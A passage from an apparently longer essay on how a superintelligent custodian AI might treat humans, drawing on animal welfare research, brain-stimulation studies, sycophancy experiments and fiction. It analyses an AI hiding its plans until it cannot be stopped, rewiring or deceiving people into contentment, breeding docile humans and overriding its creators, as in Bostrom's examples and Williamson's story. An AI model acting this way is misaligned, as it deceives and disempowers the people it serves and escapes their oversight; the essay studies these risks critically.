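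The clearest changes have come through law. Europe has required shelter or nesting material for laboratory rodents since 2010, and Canada has required it for mice since 2019, but the United States, probably the largest user of these animals, still had no such rule when Cait and colleagues wrote. *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice* (2023) connects Europe's stricter rules with growing public concern for animals. The standard has risen, but not very far. *Bored at home?* (2022) notes that some housing that counted as enriched 25 years ago, such as a cage with a cardboard tube, now only meets the basic recommendations.

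Keepers who try to improve a cage may misjudge what the animals want. Some experimenters have given rodents billiard balls, ping-pong balls or marbles. Hanno Würbel and Joseph Garner call additions without biological relevance "pseudoenrichment". An AI could make the same mistake with people if it filled their rooms with puzzles because puzzles keep them busy.

A superintelligence would differ from a mouse laboratory in ways that might help people. It would not be short of money or staff, and it should notice much sooner that stress was distorting its results. Scientists use most laboratory mice as stand-ins for humans, so they have little interest in how mice would live by choice. An AI that wanted to understand human societies would have more reason to care about natural behaviour, as biologists do when they study wild chimpanzees.

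Scientists' need for valid data has not given laboratory animals good lives. It has strengthened the argument for nests, shelters and company, which would improve many experiments, but scientists still give the same animals tumours and strokes in order to study those conditions. Even the cheap improvements spread slowly until governments required them. People under a custodian AI would have no government able to impose such requirements on it.

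## Whether an AI would make humans content instead of giving them good lives

A superintelligence might be able to make unhappy people content either by improving their lives or by altering the people themselves, just as a keeper with miserable mice can improve the cage or change the mice. Manufactured contentment is satisfaction that comes from altering people's brains, desires or beliefs rather than their circumstances. An AI that produced it could make a woman of fifty love the clean, warm rooms where it keeps her.

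An AI would have a reason to make humans content instead of giving them good lives if it cared about a measure of well-being, such as reported satisfaction or pleasure. Friends, freedom and serious work usually raise such measures, but only indirectly and up to a point. Altering people might raise them further or use fewer resources. Soares worries that there are many wrong ways to satisfy preferences, and this is one of them. An AI that checked only its measure would not detect the problem.

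### Bostrom's smiling faces

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He points out that computer languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer who wanted an AI to value it would have to define it all the way down to mathematical operations and memory addresses. Programmers might settle for a simpler goal, which the AI might then achieve in a way they never imagined. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation.

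The philosopher John Danaher goes through Bostrom's examples in a commentary for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces in a permanent grin, which is easier than thinking of jokes. If the programmers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If its goal is to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres and keeps them on a "bliss loop". The AI may understand that nobody wanted this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would therefore use that understanding only to hide its plans until nobody could stop it.

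Danaher mentions Richard Loosemore's objection that only one style of AI is this literal-minded, and that developers need not build it. Today's developers mostly build other kinds. Chatbots learn about happiness from human writing, which doesn't treat a paralysed face as a happy one. But developers still have to reward something in training, and if they reward answers that users like, a chatbot may learn to please people even when that is against their interests.

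Researchers call this sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

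In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would be rewarding it for answers that make users less willing to repair their relationships.

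The experiments are a limited guide to life under a custodian AI. A flattered user can close the chat and ask someone else's opinion, which people in an AI's care might not be able to do. The researchers measured people's intentions just after the conversation, so nobody knows how many later apologised, and a few minutes of flattery is very different from lasting contentment. But the experiments do show that people may prefer the system that serves them worse, so an AI that relied on their approval could harm them without their complaining.

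### What brain stimulation has done so far

The bliss loop requires a way to produce lasting pleasure. Scientists have looked for one since 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work to receive electrical stimulation through electrodes in their brains. For about fifty years, people assumed this stimulation caused pleasure.

Berridge and Kringelbach, in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (2011), argue that most of the brain electrodes once thought to produce pleasure probably caused wanting without liking. When stimulated, rats ate more eagerly but showed no more enjoyment of the food, judging by facial reactions such as licking their lips. In the 1960s, a young man known as B-19 pressed a button to stimulate his brain more than a thousand times in one session and protested when the researchers took it away. Yet the published reports never quote him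 as saying the stimulation felt good.

Sources disagree about whether another famous patient, an American woman who received an electrode for chronic pain, enjoyed the stimulation. In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, the science writer Lone Frank says it felt so good that the woman spent whole days on it, neglected her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Berridge and Kringelbach find no clear evidence of pleasure in the original 1986 report, which describes thirst and anxiety along with the erotic feelings. She lost much of her family life whether or not the stimulation gave her pleasure.

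Stimulation can also produce the outward signs of happiness without the feeling, so an AI that measured happiness by counting smiles could mistake an unhappy person for a happy one. *A Neuroanatomy of Positive Affect Display* describes a 66-year-old woman whose electrode controlled her tremor but gave her 10 to 12 bouts of "mirthless laughter" a day. The laughter never improved her mood, and it embarrassed her so much that she became isolated.

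Some patients report intense happiness. Frank describes a German man of 33 with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who rated his happiness at 2 out of 10 with his stimulator at 1 volt. At 4 volts he rated it at 10, with no anxiety. At 5 volts he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. He and his neurologist settled on 3 volts. A single session can't show whether a 10 would last. In other patients, episodes of abnormally raised mood usually last no more than a few days, according to *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*.

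The lasting benefits of deep brain stimulation are mostly relief from illness. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) cites an analysis of 275 patients with severe depression, half of whom responded long term. *Long-term outcomes of nucleus accumbens/anterior limb of the internal capsule* reports on 30 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who were followed for 3 to 21 years. In 22 of them, symptoms remained at least 35% milder than before treatment. Helen Mayberg, who helped develop the treatment for depression, told Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them.

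Drugs that act on dopamine have a similar limitation. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, which raises dopamine in the brain, doesn't increase the pleasure ordinary people say they feel.

None of this rules out a bliss loop. Berridge and Kringelbach describe "hotspots" in rats' brains where tiny injections of opioids and similar drugs do increase liking. The hotspots work as a network, and suppressing one can cancel the effect of stimulating another. A superintelligence could probably learn to control the whole network, though no surgeon can now.

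Mild stimulation can help people enjoy the five goods, as when a depressed patient recovers enough to see friends and go back to work. A person in permanent bliss might have all five available and use none of them. Her door could be unlocked and her neighbours kind, but she would never get up. Checking whether the goods are available can't detect this loss unless we also check whether her lack of interest is her own.

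### Desires, surroundings and breeding

An AI could instead rewrite people's desires. It might remove the fifty-year-old woman's wish for company, children and the outdoors, and make her care deeply about her puzzles. She would still have none of the five goods, but she would no longer miss them, and the AI would not have to keep stimulating her. She would have more if the AI removed only her wish to leave a certain valley, because she could still have friends there, raise a family and build boats for its lake.

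An AI that cared only about what people said wouldn't have to change their desires. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research guessed that an AI that took over with some distorted concern for humans would nearly always create crude simulated humans saying "amazing work!!!" all day.

The AI could give people false surroundings without changing their brains or desires. It could show the woman a convincing town, play every neighbour and write her letters from an invented daughter. She would believe she had a community, but nobody in it would need her, and her work would affect no one. The AI would have to watch her constantly to keep the illusion consistent.

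A shared illusion would take away less than a solitary one. If the AI put a thousand real people in the same false town, their friendships and quarrels would be real, and they could raise real children together. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds are genuine and that people can live good lives in them. His view seems more plausible for the thousand than for the woman alone. But they would still be wrong about where they were, so they could not decide to leave.

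Breeding humans to be content would take longest. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding the silver foxes that were least afraid of people. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups sought out human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters as dogs do. Ten human generations take about 250 years, though an AI that could edit embryos might need only one generation. The AI would have to decide who had children, or which genes the children carried, so people would lose control over reproduction from the start. They might keep the other four goods, but each generation would care less about freedom of movement or privacy and object less if the AI took them away.

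A breeding programme would not alter any living person, and the docile descendants would never have existed without it, so they could not complain that the AI had changed them. Parents could still object that it had taken over their families, and the first few generations probably would.

### How much an AI would save

On a living planet, an AI would need few resources to give humans real comforts, so it would save little by manufacturing contentment instead. If it altered everyone to be content with bare survival, rather than letting them live as Americans do, it would save at most 178 parts per quadrillion of the Sun's energy output, and it would have to use some of that energy to make the alterations.

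An AI could save much more by making people content to lose Earth and live in a shelter than by making them content with less heating. Altering people could also make the AI safer, since blissful people are unlikely to build a rival. So an AI that altered people for practical reasons would probably do it to take Earth or protect itself.

Whether a misaligned AI would alter people to make them more satisfied depends on the form of its goal. Suppose one AI's goal is for everyone to have a satisfaction score of at least 6 out of 10, and another's is to make scores as high as possible. The scores below are invented, and the energy figures exclude the energy used to alter people.

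| Arrangement | Satisfaction | Energy in parts per quadrillion of the Sun's output | AI that wants at least 6 | AI that wants the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare survival, unaltered | 3 | 2 | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Good lives, unaltered | 7 | 180 | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Bare survival, altered | 10 | 2 | Accepts it | Chooses it |

The first AI can reach its goal either by giving people good lives or by altering them. It will give them good lives if it values leaving people unaltered at more than 178 parts per quadrillion of the Sun's output, but will alter them if it places no value on this and counts every energy saving. The second AI will alter people even if this takes a million times as much energy as good lives would, because it cares about the extra 3 points and not about saving energy.

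A threshold protects people less if it applies to everyone at every moment. Berridge and Kringelbach cite surveys in which about 80% of people rate their current mood as positive. An AI with the goal of keeping every score above 6 might leave most people alone but alter a widow in the week after the funeral.

Bostrom also doubts that an AI with a limited goal would stop once it seemed to have reached it. As Danaher explains, an AI that only had to make a million paperclips could never be certain that it had, so it would go on making more or build a huge computer to check. An AI that only had to keep people's satisfaction above a threshold might likewise alter them, because free lives would be too unpredictable. In *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant replied that the goal could include leaving the world undisturbed, and that an AI able to understand "make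 10 paperclips" should be able to understand that too. This is a fair point about understanding, but the AI would still have to pursue the whole goal and not only the part about paperclips.

An AI that wants the highest possible score might have no use for people. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, Bostrom imagines an AI that values only pleasure and fills the universe with euphoric digital minds, stripped of every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't need. Human brains would be a poor use of its materials. It would keep people in a bliss loop only if it wanted the highest score specifically for humans who already existed. Greenblatt thinks that training could leave an AI with strong preferences about existing humans, but that on reflection it would probably endorse something less specific. That makes a world of blissful captives less likely than the argument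 from low resource use suggests.

### Whether contentment would be enough

If pleasure is all that makes a life go well, people in a bliss loop have excellent lives. The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged that premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining an experience machine. Someone floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to her brain, would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them, and want to be a certain kind of person.

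Most people say they would refuse to enter the experience machine, including 84% of students in a survey by Dan Weijers (2014). But their reasons may have little to do with wanting a real life. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% chose to stay. When told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half still did. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would use the machine but 53% would take a pill with similar effects, so some people seem to object to the tanks and wires.

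Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself, use results like these to explain the refusals without giving up their view. They say people like the life they know and can't quite believe the machine will never break down. People have also learned to value truth because it usually helps them get what they enjoy, and they go on valuing it in an imaginary case where it doesn't. This weakens Nozick's argument considerably, but it doesn't show that pleasure is the only good, since people may value truth and friendship for their own sake too. De Brigard's prisoners were also choosing between a pleasant illusion and a terrible reality, whereas a custodian AI with energy to spare could offer people a pleasant reality.

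Work on adaptive preferences gives another reason to distrust contentment, one that doesn't rely on imaginary machines. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People often lower their desires to fit what they can get, without noticing. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

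The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who did not think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme taught them about nutrition. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were generally very deprived. Nussbaum concludes that societies should ask what people are able to do and be, as well as whether they are satisfied.

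A custodian AI might produce adapted preferences without directly altering anyone's brain. After ten years in her rooms, the woman of fifty might say she liked the quiet. A daughter born there who had never seen a town might not think to ask for one.

But people who have adapted aren't always mistaken about their lives. Berridge and Kringelbach report on patients with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move little more than their eyes. In one study, 72% of those who responded said they were happy, and only 7% wanted euthanasia. An outsider would need a very good reason to tell them they were wrong. Their happiness still wouldn't excuse a doctor who could cure them and chose not to. Similarly, the woman might sincerely like the quiet, and the AI would still be wrong to keep her door locked.

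### Whether people could agree to be altered

Greenblatt counts drastic rewiring without consent as death, even if it leaves the victims delighted. This makes sense if the change destroys nearly everything a person cared about. His definition doesn't cover small changes, such as an AI secretly making everyone slightly more cheerful, which would wrong people but hardly kill them. However, an AI could make many small changes that add up to a drastic one, even though none would count as death by itself.

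He makes an exception for informed consent, which seems right in principle. Patients with depression agree to have electrodes implanted in their brains, and many are glad they did. But consent has to come before the alteration, because an AI that can rewrite desires can make anyone approve of it afterwards.

The person also needs a decent alternative. If the AI offered the woman of fifty a choice between an electrode and thirty more years alone, she might well take the electrode, but the AI would have created the misery that persuaded her. She would also need advice from someone other than the AI, because it would know which description of the procedure was most likely to make her agree, and she could not check what it told her.

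The German patient's case shows how hard it can be to interpret a request. The day after he and his neurologist settled on 3 volts, he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier". The neurologist refused, and the patient later stopped coming to check-ups. The neurologist and his colleagues wrote that raising someone's happiness in this way is not necessarily unethical, but that nobody had shown it would benefit the person. Frank asks why patients shouldn't set their own moods. One reason for caution is that stimulation can make people want more of it whether or not they enjoy it, so the stimulation itself could have caused the patient's request. A request made after a few weeks with the stimulator off would be better evidence of what he wanted.

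A custodian AI could meet all these conditions. It could give people good lives first, let them try an alteration and reverse it, and let them discuss it with unaltered friends before deciding. Some would probably choose a permanent change, and it would be hard to say the AI had wronged them. But an AI that took this much care would already be giving people good lives, and could accept it if everyone refused the alteration.

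## What human treatment of farmed, companion and conserved animals shows

Humans have almost complete power over the animals they keep, and keep them for different reasons. Farmers want output, pet owners want company, and conservationists want a species to continue. How each group treats its animals is some evidence of how an AI that kept people for a similar reason might treat them.

### Farmed animals

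A standard cage gives a laying hen about 67 square inches, less than a sheet of letter paper. Hens in cage-free barns still live indoors among thousands of others, but Poultry Times explains that they can move around, perch, scratch in litter and lay in nests.

This improvement adds little to the price of an egg. According to the US Department of Agriculture's weekly *Egg Markets Overview*, American shops in one September week advertised white eggs at an average of $2.28 a dozen from caged hens and $2.98 from cage-free ones. The difference is about 6 cents an egg. The Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* reports that American farms produced 7.86 billion table eggs in December 2025, which is about 23 for each American. At that price difference, buying only cage-free eggs would add about $1.35 a month to an average person's shopping. Shop prices are only a rough guide to what better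 housing costs a farmer, because supermarkets run promotions. In late September 2025, the department found cage-free eggs on offer for less than caged ones.

Even so, roughly 160 million American hens, or about 52%, still live in cages. USDA (2026) counted 148.8 million cage-free hens in June. Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, cites a figure from the Humane League, a campaign group, that 85% of American adults find the cages unacceptable.

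The share of American hens kept in cages has fallen quickly. In 2021, about 76% of American eggs still came from caged hens, according to Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*, which credits the change to state laws and the policies of shops, caterers and food manufacturers. Ten states have passed cage-free laws, and nearly a quarter of the population lives where eggs from farms that break the rules cannot be sold. Poultry Times' *Cage-free egg pledges yielding to market reality* reports that 229 large food companies promised to use only cage-free eggs by 2025. Hershey and Campbell's were among those that kept their pledges, but Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods missed the deadline and removed theirs, as Ohlemeier reports. Still, The Humane League (2026) says that egg producers stopped announcing new caged buildings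 in 2021.

Caged egg production can also move out of consumers' sight. The European Union has banned the barest cages since 2012, but about nine in ten of the eggs and egg products it imports come from caged hens, according to Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026). The value of egg imports rose from about €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025, although 89% of EU citizens say imported food should meet EU standards. Almost a quarter of the hens behind these imports lay eggs that are processed into liquid or dried egg for everyday foods, and shoppers who buy those foods are unlikely to ask how the hens lived.

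Farmers give hens what they need to lay eggs, such as feed, water, warmth and vaccines, and usually slaughter them at around 18 months to two years, when they lay fewer. Most improvements in hens' lives beyond those necessities came from voters and customers who could put pressure on farmers. People who worked for a custodian AI might have no outsiders to put pressure on it.

### Companion animals

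People spend much more on animals they are fond of. The American Pet Products Association estimates that Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024. That is about 50 times what it would cost, at the September price difference, to replace every egg from caged hens in the country with a cage-free one.

Much of the money spent on pets buys health care that hens do not receive, including dental work, surgery and cancer treatment. But a pet's care depends on one household's budget and attention. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and PetSmart Charities, 52% of American pet owners said they had skipped or declined veterinary care in the past year.

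Owners also harm pets by being generous. The Association for Pet Obesity Prevention found in 2022 that about 59% of American dogs and 61% of cats were overweight or obese. In an experiment that ended in 2002, researchers raised 48 Labradors in pairs and gave one dog in each pair 25% less food than the other. The dogs given less food lived for a median of 13 years, and their partners for 11.2, though the dogs given less would presumably have preferred the larger ration. Soares worries about an AI that grants whatever people ask for. Owners who shorten their dogs' lives by giving them the food they beg for are a modest parallel.

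Pets have little freedom of movement. Dogs go out when their owners choose, usually on a lead, and many American cats never go out, often because their owners fear traffic. A dog whose owner works full time in an office may spend nine hours without her, and if it lives with no other dogs, it has no other company. Sweden requires owners to let dogs out at least every six hours during the day, but most countries set no limit.

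Owners have most pets neutered, and their affection may not extend beyond their own animals. American shelters killed about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024, some only because nobody had adopted them, while other households took their own dogs and cats to the dentist. An AI that was fond of particular people could be just as indifferent to everyone else.

### Animals in zoos

Zoos keep animals partly for visitors to see, but many also aim to preserve species. In 2003, the biologists Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason compared how 35 species of carnivore fared in captivity, using data from more than 500 zoos. Species that range widely in the wild paced more and lost more of their young. Polar bears did worst, losing 65% of their infants and spending 25% of their time pacing (Associated Press, 2003). Scientific American reported that a typical polar bear enclosure was about a millionth the size of the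 animal's minimum range in the wild. Grizzly bears, Arctic foxes and mink, which travel less, coped better. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or phase them out.

Mason later helped to revise the explanation in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues, 2023), which used newer records of 13,518 births in 42 species and of pacing by 456 animals in 27 species. The size of a species' range no longer predicted how many of its young died, and the distance it travels in a day predicted neither deaths nor pacing. The important factor was whether the species is itinerant, meaning it stays in one part of its range for a while and then moves to another.

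Bandeli and colleagues measured this by dividing the distance an animal travels in a day by the distance around its yearly range. A low score means the animal uses only a small part of its range at a time. Red foxes score 1.17 and do well in captivity. Giant pandas have a small range but score only 0.04, and they are hard to breed. Even without polar bears, an extreme case, the score accounted for 44% of the variation between species in pacing, though only 16% of the variation in deaths of young.

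Pacing could therefore be a frustrated attempt to move on. If so, a zoo might help more by linking several enclosures, or by letting animals control their own light and warmth, than by building one bigger enclosure. Nobody has tested which of these works best, and carnivores are an imperfect model for people. But the finding fits the idea that freedom of movement is mostly the ability to leave. A custodian AI could give people a huge territory without letting them choose where to live.

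*Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants*, by Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, compared 786 females in European zoos with 1,089 wild African females in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and 2,905 Asian females working in Myanmar's logging camps. The median lifespan was 17 years for African elephants born in zoos and 56 for those in Amboseli, according to National Geographic's *Wild Elephants Live Longer Than Their Zoo Counterparts* (2008). Asian elephants born in zoos lived about 19 years, compared with 42 for those in the logging camps, according to National Geographic's *Zoo elephants die much earlier than wild ones*.

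Clubb and colleagues estimated that zoos worldwide spent about $53 million a year on keeping elephants, and had spent more than $540 million on better facilities over the previous decade, so these elephants were not neglected in any ordinary sense. But the researchers suspected that stress and obesity were shortening the elephants' lives. Moving an Asian elephant to another zoo raised her risk of death, and after a second move the effect lasted up to six years. Asian elephants born in zoos also died younger as adults than those captured in the wild at a median age of about three, so something before birth or in infancy seemed to do lasting harm.

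More recently, *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* (2022) found that zoo elephants' survival has improved, and that adult survival is now within the range recorded in some free-ranging populations. A study led by ZSL, the charity that runs London Zoo, found that recent survival in zoos was comparable to that in Amboseli and Myanmar, and in some cases higher. According to Species360's *ZIMS in Research*, the study used records of more than 3,000 elephants over six decades. The researchers think larger habitats, more varied diets and better veterinary care probably helped.

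Born Free, a campaign group, objects in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?* that the ZSL study relies on data from more than 60 years ago. The age of those data matters little to the comparison for recent years, though ZSL does have an interest in the result. The 17-year figure is now a poor guide to how long a zoo elephant will live, but living longer doesn't necessarily improve an elephant's welfare.

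Most zoo mammals live long lives. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, studied more than 50 species and found that 84% generally lived longer in zoos than in the wild. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* found that four species of marine mammal lived 1.65 to 3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild. Roller, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The historical development of juvenile mortality and adult longevity in zoo-kept carnivores*, found that deaths of young carnivores fell between 1950 and 2019.

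Zoos have evidently become good at giving animals what they need to survive, but pacing is harder to eliminate. In the data that Bandeli and colleagues used, polar bears that paced did so for a median of 52% of the observed time, even though they had food and veterinary care and did not need to hunt.

Concern for a species can also harm its members. *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants* notes that zoo elephants do not breed fast enough to replace themselves, and that zoos have imported 81% of the Asian elephants in Europe. People captured most of these animals in the wild. Each capture helped maintain the zoo population but took an elephant from the place and companions it knew.

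### Animals in reserves

Conservationists can also preserve a species by protecting its habitat. Amboseli's elephants live with their families, find their own food and raise their own calves, but they also face drought, disease and poachers. Their median lifespan is 56 years if only natural deaths are counted, and 36 if deaths caused by people are included.

Reserve managers usually intervene for the sake of a population or its habitat. Between 1967 and 1994, South Africa's Kruger National Park culled more than 14,000 elephants, largely to protect its vegetation. A vet may treat a wounded rhinoceros because few are left, but leave a wounded antelope untreated.

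Managers can also do harm by not intervening. At Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced reserve in the Netherlands, they let cattle, horses and red deer multiply with little interference. More than 3,000 of the animals died in the winter of 2017–18, and rangers shot most of them because they were unlikely to survive until spring. Without the fence, some might have walked to better grazing. An AI that confined people to a territory and left them alone would likewise share responsibility for any famine there, because the people could not leave.

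### What each motive supplies

The five goods are a test for human lives, so they fit animals only loosely. For example, an animal's nearest equivalent to privacy is a place to hide. The table compares the four kinds of keeping on subsistence and then on each of the five goods.

| | Caged hen | Pet dog | Zoo elephant | Elephant in a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Good while she lays | Good, often with too much food | Good | Uncertain |
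| Community | Cagemates she did not choose | People, and sometimes other dogs | A few elephants the zoo chose | Her own family |
| Freedom of movement | Almost none | The home, and walks | An enclosure | Wide, up to the boundary |
| Meaningful activity | Almost none | Play, walks and sometimes work | Some, if keepers provide it | Finding food and raising calves |
| Reproduction | The farmer decides | The owner usually prevents it | The zoo decides | Mostly her own |
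| Privacy | None | Some | Depends on the enclosure | A great deal |

Although the dog's keeper cares most about the individual, the elephant in the reserve has more of the five goods, but her subsistence is less certain. Reserve managers don't have to provide each good separately, because the elephants can get them for themselves on the land the managers protect. The zoo elephant's keeper may care just as much about the species, but she depends on the keeper for all five goods because she lives in an enclosure.

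The setting therefore seems to matter about as much as the motive. An affectionate AI could even make people's lives poorer by bringing them indoors to look after them better.

### How much people spend on weaker creatures

Christiano's case for a kind AI relies on his claim that humans would devote well over a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. On spending alone, this seems easily true. When Clubb and colleagues wrote, a millionth of the world's yearly output was about $60 million, and zoos were spending about $107 million a year on elephant upkeep and new elephant facilities. In 2024, Americans spent more than a thousandth of world output on pets.

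But Christiano means help that gives creatures what they want, and much of this spending doesn't do that. Zoos bought elephant houses partly to attract visitors, and the elephants still died young. Some of the pet money goes on costumes. Counting only spending that gives animals what they want, such as painkillers for a dog, would lower the total, but it would probably still exceed a millionth.

His critics object that the figure leaves out how people's small kindness to animals competes with much stronger desires that harm the same animals. People spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs than on animal welfare. One critic concludes that an AI's tiny preference for being nice to humans would mean little if its other preferences outweighed it. The data support the critics on how kept animals live. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60% of the world's mammals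 by weight, and wild mammals only about 4%.

Christiano accepts that people kill cows when it helps them achieve something else, but claims that they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Caged hens are a good test of this because the gain from caging them is small. Replacing every caged egg in the United States would cost about $3 billion a year at the September price difference, or one part in 10,000 of the country's output. People have so far declined to pay that, which suggests that their concern for hens has a fairly low limit.

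The limit is still far above what an AI would need to give up. Supplying eight billion people with as much energy as Americans use would take less than one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output. Improving the hens' lives takes a share about 500 million times as large. An AI could care much less about people than people care about hens and still let people live comfortably, provided it had already decided to leave them a living planet.

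The comparison of shares may be too generous to the AI, because shoppers weigh a hen's comfort against a price difference of 70 cents, not against national income, or they buy a cake and never think about the eggs in it. Much of the harm people do to animals comes from this sort of inattention. A superintelligence would know what its choices did to people, but it would still need a reason to act on that knowledge.

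### How far the comparison extends to an AI

Farming is the worst of these cases, but it may be the least relevant if Nesov is right that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a reader cited indigenous peoples and extinct species as evidence that humans have a bad record outside farming too. Another replied that people put some effort into saving endangered species and historic objects, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve humanity. The first reader agreed, but added that "we don't get to choose what existence means".

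That last point holds even if the AI has no use for people. Being useless protects an animal from the battery cage, but keepers also confine pets and zoo animals, whose labour and meat they don't need. Leaving farmed animals out of the comparison improves the outlook, mainly because it excludes the cases where the keeper gains from depriving the animal.

People can also say what they want, which should help most with a keeper who already cares. A lonely person could tell an affectionate AI that she needed friends, which a lonely dog cannot tell its owner. But speech does not give a keeper a motive to act. Hens will push through heavy doors to reach a nest box, and farmers have known for decades that they want one, yet hens in battery cages go without. Slave owners could understand everything their slaves said and still kept them enslaved.

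One of Christiano's critics makes the related argument that people learned to treat each other well over thousands of years partly because those affected could object and force a change. The critic says that animals never had that power and that humans under a custodian AI would not have it either, and so expects AIs to care about people in the way people care about animals or cultures. The history is plausible, but people have improved some animals' lives without any pressure from the animals. For example, people campaigned for cage-free laws on behalf of hens, and their success depended on having votes and money.

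Human keepers also have far fewer resources than a superintelligence would, and some of the deprivations in these cases result from that. An owner leaves her dog alone because she has to work, and a city zoo cannot give a polar bear an Arctic coast. An AI with the same intentions could do much better. The improvement in zoo elephants' survival is modest evidence that keepers who want to treat their animals well get better at it as they gain money and knowledge.

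Wealth does not help animals when their keeper wants something other than their welfare. Richer societies produced both veterinary cancer wards and industrial egg farms, because extra money let people buy more of what they already wanted. Greater resources would probably also let a superintelligence do more of what it already wanted, whether that helped or harmed humans.

The largest uncertainty is whether an AI would have any of these motives. People may love pets partly because puppies and kittens trigger feelings that evolved for human babies. An AI would have no such evolutionary history, but it would have learned from human writing, where most lessons about decent treatment concern people. If it absorbed those lessons, it might treat humans more as a conscientious official treats citizens than as a farmer treats hens. If training left it with stranger aims, neither comparison would be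 much use.

The treatment of billions of kept animals is also less evidence than it seems, because all their keepers belong to one species. It can't show how likely an AI is to be fond of people or to want to preserve them, but it is better evidence of how such an AI would treat them. Human keepers have usually provided whatever served their purpose. Whether an animal's other needs were met has depended on outside pressure or on the animal having enough room to meet them itself.

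## What fiction about humans under superintelligent keepers can show

Novelists have imagined how a person would feel about living under a keeper, something we can learn little about from how humans treat animals. Their work can help readers discover which losses they would mind most, though the stories are not evidence of what an AI will do.

### Six keepers and their motives

The keepers in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947) are the humanoids, small black robots controlled by a single brain on a distant planet. Sledge invented them after one of his earlier discoveries led to a war that ruined his world. He gave them a Prime Directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they follow it without malice. When they reach the town of Two Rivers, they give the Underhill family splendid meals and a palatial house. Then they take away anything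 that might hurt someone. Aurora Underhill loses her stove, sewing needles and sweets, and even her novels, because they are about unhappy people in danger. Her son loses his football and skates and tries to run away, but a humanoid brings him back.

Sledge had reserved the right to be free from the humanoids' interference, but they ignore it when he tries to change the directive. He later fails to destroy their central brain, collapses and accepts their help. They operate on his brain and say that his memory of inventing them was a hallucination, and he wakes up happy. Aurora's husband, terrified of the same operation, insists that he is perfectly happy too. Williamson wants readers to conclude that unlimited protection can make a life safe and empty.

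The keepers in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are Minds, AIs that run huge starships and artificial worlds. Banks writes in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) that the ships don't need humans, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". But people live for 350 to 400 years, nothing is compulsory, and as many as a tenth of them may be travelling in space at once. Even a murderer stays free, though a drone follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. Anyone can call a referendum, but machines vote too and usually carry out the result. In an interview with Jude Roberts (2014) in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, Banks said the Culture is a place humans might hope to reach once they have dealt with their stupidities. His Minds are friendly and never seized power, so the novels show life under a superintelligence at its best.

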